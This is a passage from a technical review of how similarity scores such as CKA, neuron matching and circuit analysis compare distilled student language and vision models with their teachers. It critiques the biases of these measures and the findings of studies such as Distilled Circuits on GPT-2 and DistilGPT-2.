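When Lanzillotta and colleagues repeated the comparison with small language models trained on books, the distilled student was often less similar to the teacher than the label-trained student was. They do not know why. The result is consistent with theory, since a small KL divergence guarantees very little about a language model's hidden layers, but it suggests that the results on images may not carry over to language models.

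The BERT results of Jung and colleagues are a second reason. BERT is an older language model that reads text and does not generate it. They fine-tuned a 12-layer version on nine language tasks and trained six-layer students, which started from the first six layers of the pretrained model. Their heat maps compare the last hidden layer of teacher and student on small batches of test sentences. On the diagonal, where both networks process the same sentences, the average CKA was as follows:

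| Student | Average CKA with the teacher |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.927 |
| Ordinary distillation | 0.934 |
| Feature matching on several layers | 0.937 |
| CKA included in the training loss | 0.958 |

Ordinary distillation raised the average score by only 0.007, and a jump from 0.794 to 0.910 on one task more than accounts for that gain. On six of the nine tasks, the distilled student scored slightly lower than the undistilled one. The bigger gain in the last row is expected, since those students trained on the score itself. Others have also used CKA as a loss, and *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which it worked better than a learned projection. In *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that students ended up with a higher CKA to the teacher if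 their features were matched to the teacher's through a learned map during training, even when the widths were equal and no map was necessary.

For generative models, similarity scores can depend heavily on which layers are paired. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student that began as a copy of every other teacher layer. They used 1,000 short stories and averaged the activations over each story's tokens. When they paired layers at the same relative depth, CKA was 0.9998 at the start, 0.967 in the middle and 0.790 at the end, with a mean of 0.921. When they paired layers by number, the student's last layer was matched with the teacher's sixth and scored 0.314. One would expect the near-perfect match in the early layers from the copying alone.

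In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how similar student and teacher can be before distillation starts. Their method combines three specialist teachers, for mathematics, code and logic, in one student with 1.5 billion parameters. They tried two sets of teachers. Those in the first set were the same size as the student and had been trained by reinforcement learning, starting from the student or from the same line of models. Those in the second had 7 billion parameters and wider layers, but the same number of blocks (28) and a related design. The researchers scored the similarity of each block on 24,568 tokens from the student's responses before distillation.

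With the same-size teachers, CKA averaged between 0.987 and 0.992 over the first 25 blocks and was lowest at the final block, at 0.886 to 0.930. A student distilled from such a teacher could therefore score 0.99 in its middle layers without having learned anything. With the 7-billion-parameter teachers, CKA fell to about 0.12 at block 13, was high again by block 21, and was 0.536 to 0.635 at the final block.

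### How far to trust the scores

A drop to 0.12 and back within 28 blocks looks like a large difference in computation. Much of it comes from a handful of dimensions. To see how this can happen, write $\lambda_i$ for the variances of the first layer along its principal directions, $\mu_j$ for those of the second, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the patterns that these directions trace across the inputs, each scaled to length 1. Then

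$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) weights each match between a teacher direction and a student direction by the product of their variances. Suppose a teacher's layer has two directions, with variances 10 and 1, and the student reproduces only the first. The score is 10/√101, or about 0.995 out of 1, even though the student lacks a direction that holds an eleventh of the teacher's variance.

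Fang, Hong and colleagues tested this by zeroing the 1% of dimensions with the largest activations in each block of each model (15 in the small models and 36 in the large ones).

| Comparison | All dimensions | Without the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size teachers, final block | 0.886–0.930 | 0.948–0.976 |
| 7-billion-parameter teachers, block 13 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.430–0.451 |

The dip at block 13 shrank but did not go away. For the same-size teachers, the least similar block was no longer the last one but block 18, 19 or 22, depending on the teacher. This matters because the original scores were a reason to train on the last three layers for same-size teachers and the last one for the larger teachers.

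To check those choices, Fang, Hong and colleagues trained students to match different sets of teacher layers and scored them on a scale where 0 is the untrained student and 1 is the best teacher on each benchmark. With same-size teachers, matching the last three layers scored 1.05 and matching only the last scored 0.99. With larger teachers, the two were tied, at 0.25 for three layers and 0.26 for one. They conclude that CKA alone does not determine which layers are sufficient or best. The training results support using the late layers for same-size teachers, but nobody trained a student on blocks 18 to 22 alone, so the masked scores are untested as a guide to choosing layers.

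Masking the large dimensions may well discard something the network uses. *Contravariance Theory* proposes a more principled fix, a "canonical" CKA. Raw CKA can be low for two networks that encode the same features if one of them scales features unequally, duplicates some or adds redundant ones. Duplicating A's second hidden unit, for instance, lowers its CKA with the original A to 0.95. Canonical CKA removes these differences before the comparison, so networks whose remaining features correspond score close to 1. However, this also removes information that matters for distillation, such as whether a student keeps one of its teacher's features at only a tenth of the strength.

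A single unusual input can distort the score as much as a few large dimensions can. When both layers have one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between them. If the two units are unrelated across 100 inputs and each has variance 1, adding one input on which both equal 30 raises the score from about 0 to 0.81. The obvious precaution is to recompute the score on resampled inputs, which Fang, Hong and colleagues did 200 times, resampling whole prompts.

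With few inputs, CKA also has an upward bias. If a layer has many more units than there are inputs, random activations for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so $K$ and $L$ both come out close to diagonal and therefore close to each other. For layers of independent random numbers, the score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n+p}\cdot\frac{q}{n+q}}$$

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 end in layers of 512 and 2,048 units, and pure noise of those widths would score about 0.89 on 100 images. The problem is worse for the BERT heat maps, because Jung and colleagues joined the activations of all tokens in a sentence into one vector of up to 98,304 numbers. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the bias is smaller than it would be for noise. It affects distilled and undistilled students alike, so it doesn't invalidate comparisons between them, but it does compress the differences into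 a narrow range near 1. For the tokens and widths in *Latent-MOPD*, the formula gives at most 0.09.

The standard correction leaves out the diagonals of $K$ and $L$, which compare each input with itself, and adjusts the remaining sums. *Better Teacher Better Student* (Zong, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the estimator and uses it to track the gap between student and teacher during training. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tests both versions on random matrices with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns. The uncorrected score rises with the number of columns (the formula gives 0.71 for the widest), while the corrected score shows no similarity at any width. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used the corrected version.

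The correction is imperfect, since CKA is a ratio and, according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), has no unbiased estimator. That paper instead proposes a distance between kernels, with error bounds that do not depend on the number of dimensions. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) adds a correction for recording only some of the neurons. Unrecorded neurons are mainly a problem in brain research, since an experimenter can record every unit of an artificial network.

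Most of these worries fade with enough inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports testing image models on 1 to 40 photographs from each of 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA had settled by ten per class, or 10,000 images, whereas Ojha and colleagues used 100 images. Only a version that emphasises close neighbours needed more than ten per class.

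More inputs do not help if one network carries activity that its later layers never use. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound of about $\sqrt{k/P}$ on the CKA between two representations that are identical except for a lot of noise added to one. Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the original representation and $P$ is the number of inputs, so the bound is 0.1 for two dimensions and 200 inputs. Leaving out the diagonals should help here too, up to a point, because noise spread over many units mostly affects the diagonal.

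### Do the scores track anything that matters?

Different similarity measures can give conflicting results for the same students. *RAPID* (2026) compares two ways of training students on a teacher's hidden states, a learned projection and a randomised method. It evaluates them with CKA and with representational similarity analysis, which ranks pairs of inputs by how similar they are in each network and correlates the two rankings. For students from the Gemma 3 family, the randomised method scored much higher on representational similarity analysis in every comparison, while the learned projection scored slightly higher on CKA in most.

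*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that such conflicts are common and proposes combining several measures into one. The combined score is better at separating networks trained in different ways, but makes it harder to tell which kind of similarity has changed.

A more direct test is whether the scores track behaviour. The ReSi benchmark contains networks of 14 architectures, each trained with ten random seeds, on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For the 45 pairs in each set of ten networks, it correlates each measure's similarity scores with how much the pairs differ in accuracy or in output probabilities. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports results for 24 existing measures and several new ones that combine all of a network's layers. It finds that how well a measure does depends heavily on the task,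 so no measure is a safe default. The pairs in ReSi also differ only in their seeds, and a measure that handles those well might still do badly on a large teacher and a small student.

### What a high or a low score licenses

A CKA of exactly 1 means that, on the inputs used, one layer is a rotated, rescaled and shifted copy of the other. This guarantee weakens quickly below 1, as the score of 0.995 despite a missing direction shows. A high score shows little more than that the strongest directions in the two layers arrange these inputs in much the same way.

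DistilGPT-2 had a mean CKA of 0.921 with GPT-2, but on sentences where the right continuation is the name of the person who receives something, it chose correctly 35.2% of the time, against 94.8% for its teacher. These results are compatible because Faumi and Sumanathilaka computed CKA on children's stories, averaged over all the tokens, and whatever GPT-2 uses to pick the right name would contribute little to that average. Anything a safety tester might look for that shows up only on rare inputs would also contribute almost no variance if the inputs used for CKA don't bring it out, so a student could lack it, or have it when the teacher does not, without visibly changing the score.

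A low score is even weaker evidence, at least until the experimenter has tried other pairings of layers, removed the largest dimensions and corrected for sample size. Each of these changed a score substantially in the studies above. If the score stays low after these checks, the two layers represent the inputs differently, but the networks don't necessarily follow different procedures, since A and D both add.

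To show that distillation transferred something, a study must also score the student before distillation and a student trained without the teacher, using the same inputs and estimator. By this test, the best evidence for transfer comes from image classifiers of similar design. The evidence from language models is thinner, and some of it points against transfer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report scores only after distillation, and Fang, Hong and colleagues only before it, so neither study shows how much distillation changed the scores.

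## What networks trained separately already have in common

Distillation can explain only the similarity between student and teacher that exceeds what separately trained networks would show, and separately trained networks can be very similar. Suppose a student and its teacher process 1,024 inputs, and for each input they share half of the ten nearest neighbours. That is far more than the 1% expected by chance, but it would not by itself show that the student had copied its teacher. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, found about the same overlap between many layers of Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, two language models from different developers.

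Chance is therefore too low a baseline for judging how similar a student is to its teacher. Most research on universality, the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits, uses only chance as a baseline, but its findings show how much similarity to expect without distillation.

### Matching units between networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same image classifier four times from different random starting weights. All four networks reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. They recorded every unit's activations on a large set of photographs and correlated each unit with every unit in the same layer of another network. They then matched units in two ways. One method paired each unit with its best match, even if several units shared that match. The other paired units one to one.

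The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some units recurred and others had no close counterpart. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one pairing was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to cover a subspace, such as the one for human faces, while another uses five, leaving one unit without a partner. They concluded that networks share subspaces but not the directions that span them.

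Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made the broader claim that features and circuits recur across models. They had found units that detect curves and units that detect boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four image classifiers of different design, but called this evidence "anecdotal". They also objected to earlier work that relied on correlations, because a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body will activate on many of the same photographs. Showing that a circuit recurs would require finding matching features across several layers and the same pattern of weights between them.

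Language models have far more units, which makes chance matches a bigger problem. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the neuron in each other model $m$ whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be high by luck. They therefore replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons, matched again, and subtracted the result:

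$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5. They found that 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. One, for example, responds to medical text, and another responds when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating universal neurons significantly raises the loss, and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training.

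Two models can share only 1% of their neurons and still have similar representations. If one model's layer were a random rotation of another's, their CKA would be 1, but the excess correlation would be about zero because no single neuron would match better than a mixture of neurons does. A student could therefore reproduce its teacher's representation almost exactly and share hardly any neurons with it.

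### Matching features, and how much the matching tool adds

Later work compares features instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two language models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with its own. They dropped pairs that mostly responded to punctuation or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and pairs that reused a partner. Then they checked whether the paired directions were arranged the same way in both models. As a baseline, they paired the same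 features at random.

Features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70 on a variant of canonical correlation, compared with 0.009 when paired at random. They scored only 0.195 on representational similarity analysis, which here compares the distances between features, compared with 0.0004 when paired at random. Both results are far above chance, but typically only 10–30% of pairs passed the filters, so the scores describe the features that matched best. A study using this method on a student and its teacher would need to report how many pairs passed, both for them and for a separately trained control.

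The dictionaries themselves are another source of disagreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds for the autoencoders' starting weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, first using the encoder directions and then using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

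Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations. The overlap was larger for smaller dictionaries and for an older type of autoencoder that penalises the total size of the activations.

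In these experiments both dictionaries describe the same network. A student's dictionary could share 40% of its features with its teacher's even if the two networks were identical. A low figure can't be attributed to distillation without comparing it with the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the teacher.

The missing features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features accounted for most of what is needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, and they did not recur individually, but the subspaces they lay in did. Li and colleagues saw something close to this in image classifiers eleven years earlier. The result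 suggests comparing student and teacher by subspace when individual features fail to match.

### Do networks converge as they improve?

If networks become more alike as they improve, a better student should resemble its teacher more even if the two were trained separately. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, objectives and kinds of input converge on a shared statistical model of reality. For their best-known evidence, they ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the captions through language models. Stronger language models agreed more with the vision models about which items were similar to each other.

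Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which model size alone can produce such a trend. Wider layers increase the upward bias of scores such as CKA. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs, so the reported score is higher by chance.

To correct both at once, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layer pair. After many shuffles they took the score $\tau$ that unrelated data exceeds only 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score $s$:

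$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for instance, becomes 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each score tracked the capability of the language model:

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
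| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on who is near whom, but not on overall geometry or distances.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree even on which items are close neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1% of the total, so two models can pick the same ones simply because nothing closer is available. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million image–caption pairs, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady if the neighbourhood grew with the collection. These models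 seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

Herbst and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on reasoning benchmarks. They traced part of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. On a dataset with detailed captions written by people, alignment with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia data. Correcting for size did not change the 0.66 figure. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematics problems. But they used only 1,024 items, so their result does not resolve the objection about fine detail.

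Same-modality scores matter more for distillation than the image-text scores that are mostly in dispute, since student and teacher usually read the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of photographs and compared how the models ranked pairs of captions from the same class by similarity. Across model families, the rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. With a baseline that high, this measure has almost no room to show an effect of distillation. Nearest-neighbour overlap has much more, with a baseline of roughly 0.5. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests describing what two models share by the whole set of agreement tests they pass, rather than relying on one measure.

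### One task, more than one algorithm

Two networks can have similar representations and still compute differently, because a task can have more than one natural solution. For example, networks learn at least two ways to add on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Both start by placing each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock.

A network that uses the Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), one that uses the Pizza algorithm averages the two points, then doubles the angle of the result. For 8 and 6, the average lies in the direction of seven o'clock, and doubling gives fourteen, which is two. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are proportional to

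$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the average's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but only 0.5 for 11 + 3, which also makes 2. A Clock network would produce an equally strong signal for both sums, while a Pizza network would produce a weaker one for the second. Real networks use several such circles at different speeds, so one can make up for a weak signal in another.

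Both algorithms give the right answers, so training a student only on a Pizza teacher's written answers would give it no information about which algorithm the teacher uses. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities would have to reproduce their dependence on $a-b$, though it might do so with a third algorithm.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that which of the two algorithms a network learns changes sharply with its width and the strength of its attention. Some networks learned neither, and many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Because a student is often narrower than its teacher, it could learn the other algorithm even with perfect training data. Modular addition is one of a family of problems called group operations, and Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2023 study of that family by Bilal Chughtai and co-authors as "mixed evidence" for universality.

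*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share an abstract algorithm but carry it out differently. In both, neurons fall into clusters that respond to numbers at regular intervals. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. Each cluster narrows down the answer, and together the clusters single it out, much as the Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Once the inputs are relabelled, the Pizza neurons look the same as those of a simpler network. On this account, whether Clock and Pizza networks "work the same way" depends on how detailed the comparison is.

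### When two models have the same circuit

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five senses in which a circuit in one model might correspond to a circuit in another:

- Functional: the components do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at the same point in training.
- Positional: they sit at similar depths.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way.
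- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of weight space.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason for head 2 in one model to correspond to head 2 in another.

Trott tested two of the five on a very simple component, the attention head that attends to the previous token, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 between runs of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so he did not show that they do the same job.

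More complex heads are less consistent across training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times, and matched every head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The true agreement in the middle layers may be weaker than 0.70 suggests, because attention weights are never negative and the method keeps the best of several candidates, so even unrelated heads would score well above zero. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, made heads substantially more consistent, and the residual stream varied less than the heads. A student and teacher trained with different settings could therefore differ in their heads for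 reasons unrelated to distillation.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how much circuits vary within a single model by searching for circuits on different versions of the same task and comparing the most important 5% of connections. The number of connections two circuits shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged between 0.30 and 0.66 depending on the task and model. Some of these differences affected behaviour. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on one version of a task recovered only 39% of the model's performance on another version, while the circuit found on that other version recovered 93%. An overlap of 0.5 between a student's circuit and its teacher's is therefore within the range found between circuits for different versions of a task in a single model.

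Repeating the search helps separate the dependable part of a circuit from the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran three independent searches on each of several Pythia models under five input conditions. Of the connections specific to one condition, 87–89% appeared in only one search, whereas 60–82% of those common to all five conditions appeared in all three searches. This common core gave the correct token 72–107% as much probability as the full circuit did, so comparing cores would remove much of the noise and keep most of the computation.

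## Comparing the circuits of teachers and students

In *Distilled Circuits* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Haskins and Adams looked for the circuit for the same task in a teacher and its student, then tried to match the parts one by one. They mainly compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, with DistilGPT-2, which has six such layers. They repeated parts of the work on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-billion-parameter student, Minitron.

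### How they found the circuits

The models had to continue a number sequence hidden in filler text. A prompt begins "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", goes on to a fourth number, and stops where the fifth belongs. Haskins and Adams measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. GPT-2 averaged 6.11, or odds of about 450 to 1 in favour of the right number over the last one in the prompt. DistilGPT-2 averaged 3.75, or about 43 to 1.

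The search ran on 100 prompts:

1. Record each component's average activation on corrupted prompts, whose numbers form no sequence.
2. Go through the heads and MLPs layer by layer, first backwards and then forwards, replacing each one's activation with that average. Keep a component if the logit difference falls by more than 20% of its original value.
3. Do the same for connections, using path patching. Ablating a component affects everything after it, whereas path patching replaces its activation only in what particular later components receive.
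4. Work out what the remaining heads do from their attention patterns, and test those roles by patching and by training linear probes.

With everything outside the circuit ablated, GPT-2 lost 19.0% of its logit difference and DistilGPT-2 lost 19.9%. Both losses are close to 20% mostly because the threshold was 20%. When Haskins and Adams set the threshold to 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the circuit alone kept 92%, 85%, 80%, 76% and 71% of the logit difference, close to 100% minus the threshold each time.

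Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact brought the logit difference down to −0.28 in GPT-2 and −0.31 in DistilGPT-2. So the circuits contain something the task needs, but they may also contain much that it doesn't. In the threshold tests, the circuit had 28 to 30 components, including 10 or 11 MLPs. That must be GPT-2's circuit, since DistilGPT-2 has only six MLPs. GPT-2 would probably fail at most tasks with 10 of its 12 MLPs ablated.

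### The heads, one by one

Three heads in the student's circuit do recognisably the same jobs as three heads in the teacher's. Below, 4.4 means head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero. The drops in brackets are the same losses converted to logits.

| Role | GPT-2 head | Drop when ablated | DistilGPT-2 head | Drop when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral detection | 4.4 | 33% (2.0) | 2.4 | 88% (3.3) |
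| Numeral mover | 7.11 | 42% (2.5) | 3.11 | 73% (2.7) |
| Successor | 9.1 | 35% (2.1) | 4.1 | 78% (2.9) |
| Similar members | 1.5 | 28% (1.7) | none found | – |

The numeral detection head attends from each number to the ones before it. The mover head brings information about the numbers to the final token, where the network makes its prediction. The successor head attends from that token to the last number and helps produce the next one.

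The evidence for the successor role is good. Haskins and Adams converted each head's output directly into scores for tokens and checked whether the correct number was among the top five. It was 87% of the time for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's, compared with 3% for an average head in the teacher and 5% in the student. The last number in the prompt was also among the top five 59% of the time for the teacher's head but only 4% for the student's, so the student's head seems to do a narrower job.

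Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components because it has no room for backups. Two results give this some direct support. In GPT-2, patching also restored performance through a second head in layer 4, which they take to be a backup, whereas in DistilGPT-2 the effect was concentrated in one head. A linear probe could read the next number from GPT-2's layer 8 with 75% accuracy, before the successor head in layer 9 had acted, so other components must contribute to the computation.

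But the percentages make the contrast look larger than it is, because each is relative to the model's own logit difference, and the student starts with a smaller one. Removing the mover reduces the logit difference by almost the same number of logits in both models.

The teacher's head 1.5 has no counterpart in the student. Earlier research described it as detecting repeated tokens, though the probes suggest it mainly encodes the previous number in the sequence. BERT also has a head that attends to repeated tokens, and Haskins and Adams found no counterpart in DistilBERT. They suggest students drop such a head because it matters little across tasks.

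To compare MLPs, they took the three directions in which each MLP's activations vary most and averaged the absolute cosines between corresponding directions. The student's MLP 4 scored 0.63 with the teacher's MLP 9 and 0.69 with MLP 10. The right answer also emerges around those layers in the teacher and around layer 4 in the student. They infer that the student merged these two MLPs into one. However, they don't report how similar the teacher's MLPs 9 and 10 are to each other. If the two are much alike, anything that resembles one will also resemble the other.

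They found no match in the student for the teacher's MLP 8, which pushes the answer towards the last number in the prompt. They interpret its absence as distillation filtering out an unhelpful behaviour. The effect of that behaviour is small, since ablating MLP 8 raises GPT-2's logit difference by only 0.146.

### The alignment score

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams also built an automatic score. It first gives every component an influence between 0 and 1. This is the fall in logit difference when the component is ablated, divided by the largest such fall in the same model. Components whose removal raises the logit difference get 0.

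It then measures how similar each teacher component is to each student component of the same type. For heads, the similarity $S$ is the cosine between their average activations over the dataset. For MLPs it is the average cosine described above. Each teacher component $c$ is paired with the most similar student component $c'$, and several teacher components may share a partner. The score averages over the teacher's $n$ components:

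$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} S(c,c')\,\big(1-|I_T(c)-I_S(c')|\big)$$

If a head has influence 0.8, its partner has influence 0.5, and their similarity is 0.9, the head adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the sum. The table gives the scores and each model's logit difference on 100 prompts.

| Teacher and student | Task | Alignment | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
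| Llama and Minitron | Factual questions | 0.98 | 3.42 | 2.67 |
| Llama and Minitron | Numbers | 0.98 | 3.54 | 3.91 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Numbers | 0.95 | 6.11 | 3.75 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Number words | 0.94 | 3.81 | −1.64 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Names | 0.92 | 3.26 | −0.29 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Names | 0.88 | 5.27 | 3.69 |
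| BERT and DistilBERT | Number words | 0.84 | −0.13 | −1.31 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (not a real pair) | Numbers | 0.77 | 6.11 | 0.49 |

DistilGPT-2 fails at the names task (choosing who receives something) and at continuing sequences of number words, yet its scores for the two tasks are 0.92 and 0.94. Haskins and Adams take this as a sign that the score measures internal computation that performance gaps cannot reveal. But if GPT-2 has a working circuit for a task and DistilGPT-2 does not, a measure of how well the student reproduced that circuit should be low.

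The score can be high even when the most important components match poorly, because it gives equal weight to all 156 of GPT-2's heads and MLPs, and most of them hardly matter for any one task. An unimportant head matched with an unimportant partner adds almost its full similarity to the average. If the ten most important components added nothing and the other 146 added 0.98 each, the score would still be 0.92.

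Dividing by the largest drop in each model also hides how much more the student may depend on each component. Suppose ablating three teacher components causes drops of 30%, 15% and 3%, and ablating their partners in the student causes drops of 80%, 40% and 8%. The influences are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in both models, so the score includes no penalty for the difference. The GPT-2 pair is roughly like this. Across all components, ablating one caused an average drop of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2, yet their alignment was 0.95.

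Some of that fourfold gap also arises because DistilGPT-2 has half as many components as GPT-2. If the drops added up to the same total in both models, the student's average would be double the teacher's. The ratios for the BERT and Llama pairs are 2.7 and 2.6, not far above two. For factual questions, Haskins and Adams report that 1.89% of Minitron's components and 0.66% of Llama's cause a drop of more than 10%. That works out to ten components in the student and seven in the teacher.

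They describe the students as less robust than their teachers and suggest that this could make the students fail on unusual inputs, which would matter to anyone deploying a distilled model. But their experiments remove parts of the network, which does not happen in ordinary use, and they did not test the teachers and students on unusual inputs.

To validate the score, they added random noise to the student's activations, and the score fell to about 0.2. Any similarity measure should fall when activations turn to noise, so a student that solved the task by a different method would be a harder test. They also recomputed the score with other ways of normalising and matching. The three pairs always ranked in the same order, but the GPT-2 pair's score ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. Even with the original method, that pair scored 0.865 on the 100 prompts used in this test, against 0.945 on the 384 used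 for the main results. The confidence interval around the main result was only about 0.001 wide, so it clearly omits much of the uncertainty.

### Where the student's layers came from

Cosine similarity compares two activation vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it can be near zero for separately trained networks that compute the same thing. The students in this study were apparently initialized from parts of their teachers, which made a high cosine much more likely.

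Haskins and Adams report that Minitron's developers made it by pruning Llama, keeping 16 of its 32 layers. In their appendix on the students' training, they mention only distillation and ordinary language-model training for DistilGPT-2 and DistilBERT. But Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* that they started DistilBERT from every second layer of BERT and added a loss that pulls the student's hidden states towards the same directions as the teacher's.

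The documentation for DistilGPT-2 is less explicit about copied layers. In the model card, *DistilGPT2*, Hugging Face describes a procedure similar to DistilBERT's but does not mention copying layers. In the notes to the training code, *Distil*, its developers report that they applied the same method to GPT-2, and they recommend starting a student from a few of its teacher's layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe DistilGPT-2 as starting from every other layer of GPT-2.

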